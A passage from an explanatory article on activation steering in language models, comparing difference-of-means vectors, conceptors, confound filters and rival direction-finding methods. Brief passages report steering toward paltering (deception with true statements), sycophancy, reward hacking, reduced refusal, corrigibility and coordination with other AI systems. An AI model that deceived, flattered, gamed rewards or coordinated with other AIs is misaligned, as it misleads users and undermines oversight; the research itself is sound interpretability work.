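Without matched pairs, the vector can also pick up features that accompany the behaviour. If models tend to backtrack late in a chain of thought, or begin with the same few words when they do, the vector will also encode late position and those words. On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors increased the behaviours and subtracting the vectors reduced or suppressed those behaviours, but a vector that also encoded late position might do the same.

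### What the negative set changes in real models

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared the same positive sentences with several sets of negative sentences. They wrote 312 sentences on sentiment, political leaning and depression, with several versions for each topic. In the positive sentence about a film, the speaker calls it wonderfully engaging. In the alternatives, the speaker calls it painfully dull, mentions watching it in the evening, or reports having no strong feelings about it.

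For each negative set, they computed the difference of means on some topics and compared it with the difference on topics they had held out. Their score is the share of the held-out difference's squared length that lies along the first vector, which is the squared cosine between the two. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Positive set | Contrast with the opposite | Contrast with a neutral description | Contrast with stated absence or indecision |
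|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 24% | 53% | 88% |
| Left-leaning policy | 14% | 62% | 58% |
| Depression | 23% | 35% | 80% |

The opposite of depression here is flourishing, and the neutral description is ordinary functioning. Some of these figures are imprecise, such as the one for ordinary functioning, which has a 95% interval from 12% to 68%.

Vectors from a contrast with the opposite agree least across topics, but they aren't necessarily the worst. Left- and right-leaning positions on health insurance differ in other ways than positions on gun control do. But on any topic, a left-leaning sentence takes a position and an undecided one doesn't. The vector from left-leaning minus undecided sentences may therefore consist largely of "has an opinion", just as love minus neutral consists largely of intensity. Wording may also make vectors agree across topics. "My usual hobbies have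 lost all their appeal" and its stated absence, "My usual hobbies have not lost their ordinary appeal", differ by a "not" that could recur on every topic.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two opposites apart, froze it, and added vectors of equal length to held-out activations. Across the five models they studied, bipolar vectors, which are built against the opposite, raised the score for the positive pole by an average of 0.29 standardised units. Vectors built against neutral or absent text raised it by 0.055, and in Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct the political ones slightly lowered it. The test favours bipolar vectors because the classifier measures the difference they were built from. Even so, a vector that agrees well across topics can do little to move text from one pole towards the other.

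### Conceptors

A difference of means reduces each set of texts to its average and ignores how individual texts vary around it. A *conceptor* is a filter that uses this variation. It measures how far an activation lies from a reference point along each of several directions, then multiplies each distance by a gain between 0 and 1. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) calls this a soft projection, because an ordinary projection has only gains of 0 and 1.

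The gain depends on how much the example activations vary along a direction:

gain = r / (r + λ)

Here r is the variance along the direction, and the experimenter chooses λ. When r is much larger than λ, the gain is close to 1, so the filter keeps nearly all of the component along that direction. The directions are the perpendicular axes along which the examples vary, starting with the one where they vary most.

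A conceptor can be fitted to positive texts alone, without a negative set, as Postmus and Abreu did for function vectors in GPT-J-6B. For naming capitals, their best conceptor reached 82% accuracy without mean-centring and 85% with it, while adding an average activation reached only 32% without centring and 64% with it. A conceptor still needs a reference point, which is zero when the activations are not centred.

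Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fit conceptors to both sets pooled together, with the pooled average as the reference point. For two sets of equal weight, the variance along a direction w of length 1 is

r = (average variance within the sets) + (δ·w)² / 4

where δ is the difference of means. The first term is the within-pole spread, and the second is the separation between the two means.

For the cheerful and gloomy texts from the first section, the difference of means is (3, 4), with length 5, and the average variance within the two sets is 1 in every direction. So r is 1 + 25/4 = 7.25 along the difference of means and 1 perpendicular to it. With λ = 1, the gains are 0.88 and 0.5. The conceptor keeps more of the variation along the difference of means, but it also keeps half of the perpendicular variation, which the difference of means does not capture.

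Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues prove that a pooled conceptor is always the sum of three parts. In the example, they contribute these gains:

| Part of the conceptor | Along the difference of means | Perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of two filters, one fitted to each set | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Covariance shape | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Mean separation | 0.38 | 0 |
| Total | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The covariance-shape part is nonzero because the two cheerful texts differ along one diagonal and the two gloomy texts along the other. It would be zero if both sets varied in the same way.

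### How much of a new contrast does a conceptor keep?

A pooled conceptor is almost certain to capture the difference of means of its own examples, because the separation between the means adds to the variance. A harder test uses texts from a source left out of the fit. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues ran this test on 1,400 product, film and restaurant reviews, 994 tweets for or against five political topics, and 196 sentences on fourteen aspects of depression. They left out one group at a time, such as all the film reviews, and fitted a conceptor to the rest. They then measured how much of the squared length of the left-out group's difference of means lay within the conceptor's 20 strongest directions.

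| Model | Sentiment | Political stance | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 76% | 52% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74% | 49% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 96% | 74% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 58% | 82% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 43% | 30% | 30% |

Twenty random directions would capture about 1% or less in these spaces, which have 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions. That is easy to beat, because the main directions of variation in any similar text might capture much more. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues therefore used their own sentences to compare conceptors fitted to opinionated sentences with conceptors fitted to neutral ones on the same topics. The conceptors fitted to opinionated sentences captured more of a left-out topic's contrast in all 40 settings they tried. For sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, they captured 36% on average, compared with 10% and 12% for conceptors fitted to two kinds of neutral sentence.

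Fitting both poles helped mainly because it set the reference point. The pooled fit captured more than a fit to the positive pole alone in all fifteen combinations of model and data when each fit used its own average as the reference point, but in only four when all the fits shared one. A fit to positive texts can therefore do as well as a pooled fit, but finding the shared reference point requires texts from both poles.

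Keeping more directions does not always help. In 25 of 30 comparisons, the mean-separation part alone predicted which pole a sentence belonged to better than the conceptor's 20 strongest directions did. The extra directions preserve variation within each pole, which helps little in telling the poles apart.

### Strengthening whichever pole is present

Adding a fixed vector pushes every text the same way, so it can't make cheerful texts more cheerful and gloomy texts gloomier. A conceptor can be used to do both:

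h' = h + t·C(h − c)

Here c is the midpoint between the two averages, C applies the conceptor's gains, and t is a strength. In the toy example with t = 1, the cheerful centroid moves from 2.5 to 4.7 beyond the midpoint along the difference of means. The gloomy centroid moves equally far in the opposite direction.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested this with their frozen classifier, counting a success when the average evidence rose at all for both poles. Conceptors with 20 directions succeeded in all 30 conditions when the fit contrasted opposites, but in only 7 when it contrasted the positive pole with a neutral or absent reference. The gains were small, about 0.03 standardised units for each pole, and the 30 conditions included each bipolar fit twice.

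Much of this advantage came from the contrast itself. Amplifying each activation's position along only the bipolar difference of means also succeeded in all 30 conditions and produced larger average gains (0.13 and 0.15). But it was less consistent, raising the evidence for both poles in 38 of the 60 separate fits behind these averages, compared with 56 for the conceptor.

Including texts from both poles was not enough to get this result. The experimenters succeeded in none of the 30 conditions when they pooled the two poles into one positive set, contrasted it with neutral text and amplified along that difference. The love example shows why. The pooled love and hate texts average (10, 1, 1, 3, 0.5), and subtracting the neutral average leaves (0, 1, 1, 3, −0.5), which is mostly emotional intensity. Love and hate lie on the same side of neutral along that direction, so amplifying it moves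 both the same way.

In a final experiment, a language-model judge compared steered and unsteered responses and picked the one that expressed the input's own pole more strongly. Filtering with a conceptor won 47% of these comparisons, adding the difference of means won 13%, and asking the model for a stronger response won 74%. Addition pushes the wrong way for half of the inputs, but that can't fully explain its low score, because it won only 16% on positive reviews, where it pushes the right way. The steering strength or layer may not have suited addition.

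## What unintended content do contrast vectors carry, and can it be filtered out?

*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) describes a smile vector that also carried gender. Balancing the photographs by gender fixed this. The same method works for any confound that the experimenter knows about and can label, but a confound that nobody thought of remains in the vector. Only the average of each property has to match across the two sets, so an experimenter can balance several properties at once.

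For language models, one known confound is the answer letter in multiple-choice pairs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that vectors built from such pairs worked much better on some questions than on others. For some concepts, this variation depended partly on superficial features of the answers, such as which letter labelled the desired answer.

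Other contrasting prompts differ in too many ways to balance. One exploratory experiment on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, sought a vector for paltering, which means deceiving people with technically true statements. The positive prompts told the model to be a car salesman who spins flaws as features, and the negative prompts told it to be an honest mechanic. Both personas answered the same five questions about a faulty car. Subtraction therefore removed the shared content about the car, but the vector still carried all the other differences between the salesman and the mechanic along with paltering.

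Adding the vector outside the car domain tended to produce theatrical, high-pressure rhetoric instead of careful half-truths, and at higher strengths the text became incoherent. Subtracting it made hateful and overexcited personas report the facts drily. The vector seems to have carried several traits of a theatrical performance. These results are more illustrative than conclusive because the test used five questions and only one random vector for comparison, and the outputs were judged by eye.

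### Removing part of a vector

Instead of repairing the texts, an experimenter can build the vector first and then remove the unwanted part. If g is a direction of length 1 for the confound, the filtered vector is

v' = v − (v·g)g

This is the same arithmetic as projecting a direction out of a running model's activations, but the experimenter applies it once, to the steering vector. The model's own activations keep their component along g.

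The concept may also lie partly along g, in which case the filter removes part of the concept too. If the cosine between the concept and g is ρ, the filter leaves √(1 − ρ²) of the concept's length. It removes about 5% of the length at a cosine of 0.3, 20% at 0.6 and 40% at 0.8. Rescaling the filtered vector restores its length but not its direction, so a higher steering strength can't make up for the loss.

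In the love example, removing emotional intensity from the love-minus-neutral vector raises its cosine with pure love from 0.55 to 1, but lowers its cosine with passionate love from 0.98 to 0.71. Whether this makes the vector better or worse depends only on what the experimenter wants to use it for.

Nobody has a ready-made g for every confound, so automatic filters need a rule for guessing which parts of a vector are unintended. These rules fail in different ways.

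### Removing what varies in neutral text

One rule, from work on emotion vectors, is that directions along which neutral text varies a lot can't be specific to an emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, described such vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. According to Khan and colleagues, the vectors affected the model's preferences, sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

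*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) applies a recipe of this kind to models that read both text and images. For text, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on stories that convey each of six emotions, and average the activations from token 50 onward. The late start follows Sofroniew and colleagues, and presumably gives a story time to establish its emotion.
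2. Subtract the mean over the six emotions.
3. Run the model on neutral material and find the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. The technique for this is principal component analysis, or PCA.
4. Take the leading directions, as many as it takes to explain at least 50% of the variance, and remove the emotion vector's component along each of them.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) uses a shorter version of the procedure on two open models, with nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral ones. It applies the neutral filter right after averaging, without subtracting a mean over emotions. Forty stories can vary along at most 39 directions, so the filter may miss many kinds of ordinary variation.

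Khan and colleagues compared vectors with and without the neutral filter. They took 7,417 texts labelled with one of eight emotions, contrasted each emotion with the average of the other seven, and estimated the neutral directions from 12,810 separate texts. Filtering improved emotion recognition with the vectors on held-out text. It also brought the direction from negative to positive emotions closer to an ordinary sentiment direction.

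Filtering helped with steering too. Khan and colleagues added the negative-to-positive direction to the activations and measured how far the model's preference between the labels "positive" and "negative" moved. The unfiltered direction moved this preference less than the strongest of 50 random directions of the same length did, while the filtered direction moved it more than any of them. A likely explanation is that the neutral directions made up much of the unfiltered vector's length without affecting the label.

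Filtering did not consistently help classifiers that predicted sentiment from the emotion projections. Khan and colleagues had warned that the filter might discard information about sentiment, since neutral text can vary along some of the same directions. They chose the layer for each model using only the filtered vectors, which may have given those vectors an advantage.

The filter also fails to remove unintended content that hardly varies within the neutral set. If every emotional story is dramatic and every neutral one is calm, for example, the filter leaves drama in the vector. Subtracting the mean over emotions does remove the part of the drama that all the emotions share.

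### Removing what other concepts vary along

A filter can also be learned from texts about other concepts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called Contrastive Covariance Steering. Four of the paper's five authors list the AI company Tavus as an affiliation.

The method starts from several classes of text, one per concept, and measures every activation from the grand mean of the classes. For a direction w of length 1, let T(w) be the average squared distance of the target class from the grand mean along w. Let N(w) be the same quantity averaged over the other classes. The score of the direction is

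score(w) = T(w) − r·N(w)

where r sets how heavily the method penalises variation in the other classes. The method keeps the k perpendicular directions with the highest total score, which a standard matrix calculation finds without any training. The steering vector is the target's displacement from the grand mean, projected onto those k directions:

v = P(target centroid − grand mean)

Here P keeps only the components along the chosen directions. Distances are measured from the grand mean rather than from each class's mean, so a direction scores badly if, along it, another class varies a lot or has a mean far from the grand mean.

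A small example with invented numbers shows what the penalty does. Let the target's displacement be (2, 3), with 2 of the concept and 3 of a second property, and let the target texts have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the other classes, let N be 1 along the concept and let the two properties be uncorrelated. With k = 1, the results are:

| N along the second property | Penalty r | Cosine of the vector with the concept |
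|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | any | 0.55 |

If the second property is topic, and the other classes cover many topics, the filter works very well. If only the target texts have the property, such as an odd format, the filter doesn't remove it, however large r is, because the other classes don't vary along it. If the property is emotional intensity, and the other classes are other emotions, the filter removes it as efficiently as it removed topic, because the calculation doesn't distinguish a confound from a part of the concept that other concepts share.

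Xenos and colleagues tested the favourable case by deliberately over-representing one topic in the data. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts include dog training, islands and regulatory compliance. They sorted the instructions into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size. One had the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single group. The score, from 0 to 2, combines a language-model judge's ratings for concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

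| Vector | Score with skewed topics | Cosine with the planted topic |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement from the grand mean, unfiltered | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Oracle, which removes the known topic direction | 0.583 | 0 |

The skew in the natural mix lowered the unfiltered vector's score by 46%, to 0.565. The filtered vector kept 88% of its balanced score and closed about 86% of the gap between the unfiltered vector and the oracle, without using topic labels.

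This is good evidence that an unlabelled confound can ruin a vector and that a filter can find it. But topic is an easy confound to find, because most collections of instructions vary a lot in topic. The experiment doesn't test a confound found only in the target texts, and the example suggests that the filter would miss one.

The filter also helped without a planted confound. On AxBench, it raised the score of an ordinary difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36 points and that of the displacement from the grand mean by 0.17 to 0.19 points. The second gain may be smaller because subtracting the grand mean had already removed some of the same material. Part of the filtered vectors' advantage came from tuning, since the experimenters chose k and r separately for each concept. Fixing k at 32 and r at 1 for every concept lowered the AxBench scores by 0.14 to 0.19 points, but the filtered vectors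 still beat the six rival steering methods in ten of twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

Twenty-three human raters, who didn't know which method had produced each response, ranked five conditions in the same order as the judge, with the filtered vectors first. The raters found more of the concept in the filtered responses, but steering with filtered vectors still had side effects, sometimes reducing fluency and relevance. The responses were at least as fluent as the unsteered model's for 67% of the instructions and at least as relevant for 59%.

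### Does the filter remove part of the concept?

Xenos and colleagues did not measure how much of each concept their filter removed, but two of their results give indirect evidence. In one experiment, they varied the number of other concepts the filter could learn from. Five or ten concepts gave most of the benefit. The average score was 0.811 with ten, 0.814 with twenty, and lower with fifty. They suggest that a large pool may add noise or concepts that correlate with the target, but they did not test which caused the drop.

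For each emotion, the experimenters tried several values of r and kept the one that worked best on the evaluation prompts. A value of 0 means no penalty on what other emotions share.

| Emotion | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Sadness | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Fear | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Surprise | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Anger | 0 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Disgust | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
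| Contempt | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Tuning always set a heavy penalty for happiness, the only plainly pleasant emotion in the list, and almost none for contempt and disgust, which closely resemble each other and anger. That is the pattern to expect if penalising shared variation removes something essential from emotions that closely resemble others. Overall, tuning set the penalty to zero for 5 of the 21 combinations of emotion and model, compared with only 8 of 150 on AxBench, where the concepts are less related.

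The pattern is suggestive at best, because the choices rest on 55 prompts per emotion, k changed along with r, and the experimenters did not set out to test this. Still, it is a practical reason to pick other classes that share the target's likely confounds but little of its meaning.

### Keeping the features that differ most

The features of a sparse autoencoder offer another way to filter. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, used published autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They took these steps:

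1. They ran the positive and negative examples through the model, and passed the activation of each example's last token through the autoencoder.
2. They averaged each feature over the positive set and over the negative set, and ranked the features by the size of the difference.
3. They kept the top k features, set the others to zero and rebuilt the activations.
4. They added back the part of each original activation that the autoencoder had failed to capture.
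5. They computed the difference of means from the rebuilt activations.

In terms of the earlier formula for v, this procedure keeps the largest terms and drops the small ones:

v' = sum over the kept features of (pⱼ − nⱼ)fⱼ + e

where e is the average difference in what the autoencoder missed.

The filter therefore removes small accidental differences, which a larger dataset would also shrink, but keeps confounds that differ strongly between the sets, because these rank near the top of the list. If the positive answer were always A, the features for the letter would be among the first it kept. It also leaves everything in e unfiltered.

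Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, including refusal and sycophancy, with 50 questions for each. They measured how many percentage points steering added to the share of answers showing the behaviour. They report that filtering improved the difference of means for five of the six, but that compares the unfiltered vector with the best of four values of k for each behaviour, on the same questions. Averaging their results over the six behaviours at each fixed k gives a more modest picture:

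| Source of the vector | Unfiltered | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| Linear classifier | 17.3 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 12.3 |

For difference-of-means vectors, filtering with the best fixed k adds fewer than four points, and a single answer changes a behaviour's score by two points. For vectors taken from the weights of a linear classifier, filtering lowers the average at every k. The largest drop is for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, where the gain from steering falls from 24 points to between 4 and 12. Filtering may have removed features that the classifier needed, but training on rebuilt activations could also have made the classifier worse.

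To check that the discarded features were noise, Zhao and colleagues put them back at increasing strength, up to a scale factor of 12, and steering generally got worse. This shows that the features do harm when amplified. But the small and uneven gains from removing them suggest that they often do no harm at their original strength.

### Taking a vector apart

An automatic filter relies on assumptions about which content the experimenter wants. Hiramatsu and colleagues' method, Steering Vector Dissection, instead splits a vector into parts that a person can inspect and then keep or discard.

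Their main example contrasts PubMedQA, a set of questions and answers about biomedical research, with Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They chose Alpaca so that the subtraction would cancel generic assistant behaviour. The texts don't come in matched pairs, so the procedure has to create them:

1. For every token in the positive responses, they find the most similar token activation from the negative responses, by cosine, within the same batch. Several positive tokens may share one negative partner.
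2. They subtract the partner's activation. If the two tokens play a similar role, the difference should mostly reflect their contexts.
3. They train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences, with only 16 features, of which about four are active at a time. It rebuilds each difference as a sum of feature directions with weights that are never negative.
4. They steer the model with each of the 16 directions and ask a language model to describe what changed.
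5. They discard directions that have nothing to do with the positive texts, directions whose effect on new instructions doesn't match the description, and duplicates.

For Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20, four directions remained, corresponding to cell signalling and gene regulation, medical treatments and procedures, research studies and findings, and clinical discussion of disease. A difference of means between the same datasets mixes all four. Someone who wanted the model to discuss medicine would probably call the research direction a confound, since it reflects where the questions came from, but would keep it if they wanted answers in the style of a research abstract.

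The trained autoencoders rebuilt the difference of means with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, using between 9 and 14 of the 16 directions. This supports the claim that the difference of means is a mixture. The directions therefore account for nearly all of the vector, but only some of them have a usable description.

To measure how consistent each vector's effect was, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered responses to 128 general instructions. A language model named the most prominent concept that steering had added to each response, and the score is the average similarity between those names. They also tried two simpler sources of directions, with the same descriptions and the same selection. One was singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions accounting for most of the size of the differences. The other was to pick 16 of the token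 differences at random. These are the PubMedQA scores, averaged over the directions that survived:

| Model and layer | Difference of means | Autoencoder | Singular value decomposition | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.396 | 0.209 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 | 0.452 | 0.187 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 | 0.554 | 0.249 |
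| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 | 0.325 | 0.389 |

The component directions have more consistent effects than the full contrast vector. Singular value decomposition also gives this result and scored higher than the autoencoder in three of the four settings, although its directions had different meanings, including climate change and neural networks. Selection alone also helps a little, as the random differences show, but only 13 of them passed selection across the study's two datasets, compared with 36 autoencoder directions.

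A high score means only that a vector has the same effect every time, so a high-scoring vector may not isolate a concept. For example, one surviving direction in Llama-3.1-8B made the model use the word "patients" frequently, and an effect that narrow could score very well. Language models also wrote the descriptions, judged their relevance and named the added concepts, and Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels to check this work against.

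A vector has no single correct list of parts. Retraining from a different random starting point gave similar but not identical directions. On the second dataset, increasing the number of features from 16 to 128 raised the number of surviving directions from 7 to 33, with finer distinctions between them.

Researchers can remove an unwanted part of a contrast vector once they have identified it. Hiramatsu and colleagues tried this on a vector that contrasted unsafe with safe responses. They found that it contained parts working against each other, so removing one changed the model's behaviour noticeably at the earlier of two layers and much less at the later one.

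Hiramatsu and colleagues removed the unwanted part by projection, using the formula for v' above, which again risks removing some of the concept. Their directions have distinguishable effects on the text, but they don't claim that the directions are perpendicular. Suppose the wanted part is a = (1, 0), the unwanted part is g = (0.6, 0.8), and the vector is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Projecting out g leaves (0.64, −0.48), which has only 0.8 of the length of a and a cosine of 0.8 with it. Subtracting g in the amount that the autoencoder assigned to it would leave exactly (1, 0), if the decomposition is accurate, but another training run might have divided the same vector differently.

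## How does the difference of means compare with other ways of finding a direction?

Filters such as Contrastive Covariance Steering start from averages and remove parts of the result. Other methods, often using the same positive and negative texts, find the direction that best separates the two sets, the direction along which activations vary most, or the vector that makes the model most likely to write the wanted text. The resulting directions can be very different.

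### How the rivals work

A *linear classifier*, or probe, computes w·h + b for each activation h. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that the result is high for positive texts and low for negative ones. The experimenter then uses w as the steering direction. According to Im and Li, Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method for making models more truthful, gets its vectors this way.

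*Fisher's discriminant* pursues the same goal with a formula. It picks the direction along which the gap between the two centroids is largest compared with the spread within each set:

w = S⁻¹δ

Fisher's discriminant is the direction S⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference of means and S⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix S. The covariance matrix measures how much each coordinate varies within the sets and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks δ along directions where the activations vary a lot and stretches it along directions where they vary little. If the activations vary equally in every direction, Fisher's discriminant points the same way as the difference of means.

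Zou and colleagues (2023) use *principal component analysis*, which Im and Li describe as finding the direction along which the paired differences vary most. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), so their average is (3, 0). The analysis normally subtracts this average first, leaving (0, 1) and (0, −1). The main direction of variation is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the difference of means. Without the subtraction, the result is (1, 0), the same direction as the difference of means. But if the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the result is (0, 1) with or without the subtraction, even though their average is (1, 0). A principal component also has no sign, so the experimenter has to work out which of its two opposite directions leads to the concept.

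A *recursive feature machine*, presented as a steering method in *Science* in 2026, can handle a concept even when no flat boundary separates examples with the concept from examples without it. It predicts an activation's label from its similarity to the training examples, then measures how steeply the prediction changes along each direction, averaged over those examples. It stretches the space along the steep directions, refits the predictor and repeats. The steepest direction after the last round becomes the steering vector.

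A *sparse autoencoder* supplies thousands of ready-made directions. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) calls them "a rich dictionary of potential steering vectors". The autoencoder learns them without labels, so the experimenter has to find the one that matches the concept, if there is one.

Finally, an experimenter can train the vector by *gradient descent* while keeping the model's weights fixed. The procedure adds a vector to the activations while the model processes an instruction and a response that shows the concept, then repeatedly adjusts the vector to make that response more probable. Unlike the other methods, this one finds the direction from the vector's effect on the model's output.

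### Reading a concept and writing it

The direction that best detects a concept may be a poor direction for steering. Haufe and colleagues (2014) explained why in work on brain imaging. A *filter* is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from noisy measurements, while a *pattern* is the way the signal changes those measurements. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) applies this distinction to sparse autoencoders. The encoder weights detect a feature, so they may also reflect other signals. The paper represents a feature by its decoder weights, which rebuild the activation from its features.

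Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is cheerfulness plus 0.8 times text length plus random noise, and the second is text length. The cheerful and gloomy texts are equally long on average, and their centroids differ by 1 in the first coordinate, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Within each set, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8.

Fisher's formula gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), 39 degrees from the difference of means. If the activations follow a bell curve and the sets are equally large, the two directions compare as follows.

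| Direction used to classify | Gap between centroids | Standard deviation within each set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| Fisher's discriminant, (1, −0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 80% |

Text length has the same average in both sets, so it can't distinguish them by itself. But subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first removes length's contribution and leaves cheerfulness plus a little noise.

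For steering, (1, 0) is the better direction. Adding it to every gloomy activation raises cheerfulness by 1 and leaves text length unchanged, which moves the gloomy centroid exactly onto the cheerful one. Adding (1, −0.8) also lowers the text-length coordinate by 0.8, although cheerful texts are no shorter than gloomy ones. This side effect comes from the −0.8 that was included to cancel noise.

Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix turns it back into a pattern. Here, S times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along the difference of means again. If the two sets of texts differ in anything besides the concept, the pattern can still include that difference.

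### A guarantee for the worst case

Later layers might themselves read cheerfulness with the filter (1, −0.8). For vectors of equal length, adding the filter would then change their reading by 28% more than adding the difference of means. Experimenters rarely know how the later layers read a concept, so Nora Belrose asked which direction is safest when they don't. Her argument, on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, makes three assumptions:

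- The model's own version of the concept may differ from the experimenter's, but a linear predictor, β·h + α, gives its value.
- This predictor does better on the experimenter's labels than the best constant guess.
- The penalty for errors never rises when the predictor's score goes up on a positive text or down on a negative one. It is also convex, so replacing the scores of a group of texts with their average never raises the group's average penalty.

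It follows that β has a positive dot product with the difference of means, δ. If β·δ were zero or negative, the predictor's average score would be no higher on positive texts than on negative ones. Replacing every score with the average for its set can't raise the penalty, because the penalty is convex. Replacing both averages with the overall average can't raise it either, because this never lowers the scores of positive texts or raises those of negative texts. The result is a constant guess that does at least as well as the predictor, which contradicts the second assumption.

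Adding a vector u changes the prediction by β·u, so adding δ always moves it the right way. No other direction has this guarantee. Belrose also proves that any β with a positive dot product with δ can beat the best constant prediction, given a suitable scale and constant term. For any direction other than δ's, some such β has a negative dot product with it, so adding a vector in that direction moves the prediction the wrong way.

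In the worked example, suppose the later layers use β = (1, 2), a weak predictor that beats guessing with an accuracy of 57%. Adding the difference of means raises its output by 1, while adding Fisher's direction, (1, −0.8), lowers it by 0.6. If the later layers happen to use Fisher's direction, adding the difference of means has less effect than adding Fisher's direction, but it never pushes a useful linear predictor the wrong way.

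The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, so the change can be arbitrarily small. It also doesn't apply if the model represents the concept nonlinearly, and it doesn't cover the quality of the steered text.

The argument also does not show that the difference of means isolates the concept. If the cheerful texts are longer on average, text length predicts the labels better than a constant does, so the theorem guarantees that adding δ also raises the reading of text length. A follow-up post by EleutherAI gives a similar result for erasing a concept.

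### The best average shift

Im and Li defend the difference of means in another way. They treat steering as an attempt to move each negative activation onto its positive partner, and look for the vector v that minimises the average squared error:

average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

If d is the difference within a pair and d̄ is the average of these differences, the error splits into two parts:

average of ‖d − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

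Only the second part depends on v, and it is zero when v = d̄. The mean of the paired differences is therefore the best single shift, provided the averages are finite.

The theorem holds for any distribution of activations, but it depends on the chosen objective. That objective counts errors in all coordinates equally, whether or not later layers use them, and v scores better for reproducing any confound. The vector gives the best average match to the positive set, which may not be the best way to produce the concept.

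Im and Li tested the methods on seven behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding every vector at layer 13. They chose each multiplier using separate validation questions. On average across the behaviours, the steered model chose the wanted answer 75% of the time with the mean of differences, 57% with classifier weights, and 53% with the principal component of either the differences or the activations. The mean of differences also did best when they subtracted the vectors to suppress the behaviours.

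Some of this gap may come from the vectors' lengths. The multipliers ranged from 0.5 to 3 for every method, but the mean of differences kept its natural length and the principal components had length 1. Im and Li's illustration includes a classifier vector that points in nearly the right direction but is much too short. But length can't fully explain why the principal components did worse, because for corrigibility, the positive and negative activations separated along the mean of differences and the classifier weights, but not along either principal component.

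### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest early comparison, tested methods on both detecting concepts and steering the model. It took 500 concepts from published descriptions of autoencoder features and tested each method at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive.

For detection, they measured how often a method scored a random positive text above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. Some negatives were deliberately hard, using a word related to the concept in a different sense. For steering, they had the model respond to ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the other five on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2. These are the averages over the four layers:

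| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only to produce positive responses | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Principal component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
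| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component of the positive texts | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The linear classifier matches the difference of means at detecting concepts but steers less than half as well, as the distinction between filters and patterns predicts. Similarly, choosing the autoencoder features with labelled texts raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

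The high detection scores don't require a deep understanding of the concepts. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, probably because the positive texts often used predictable vocabulary.

The difference of means beat every other method that didn't train a vector on the model's output, but its steering score was still low. Asking for the concept in a prompt scored nearly four times as high. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small trained corrections to its weights, scored 0.615.

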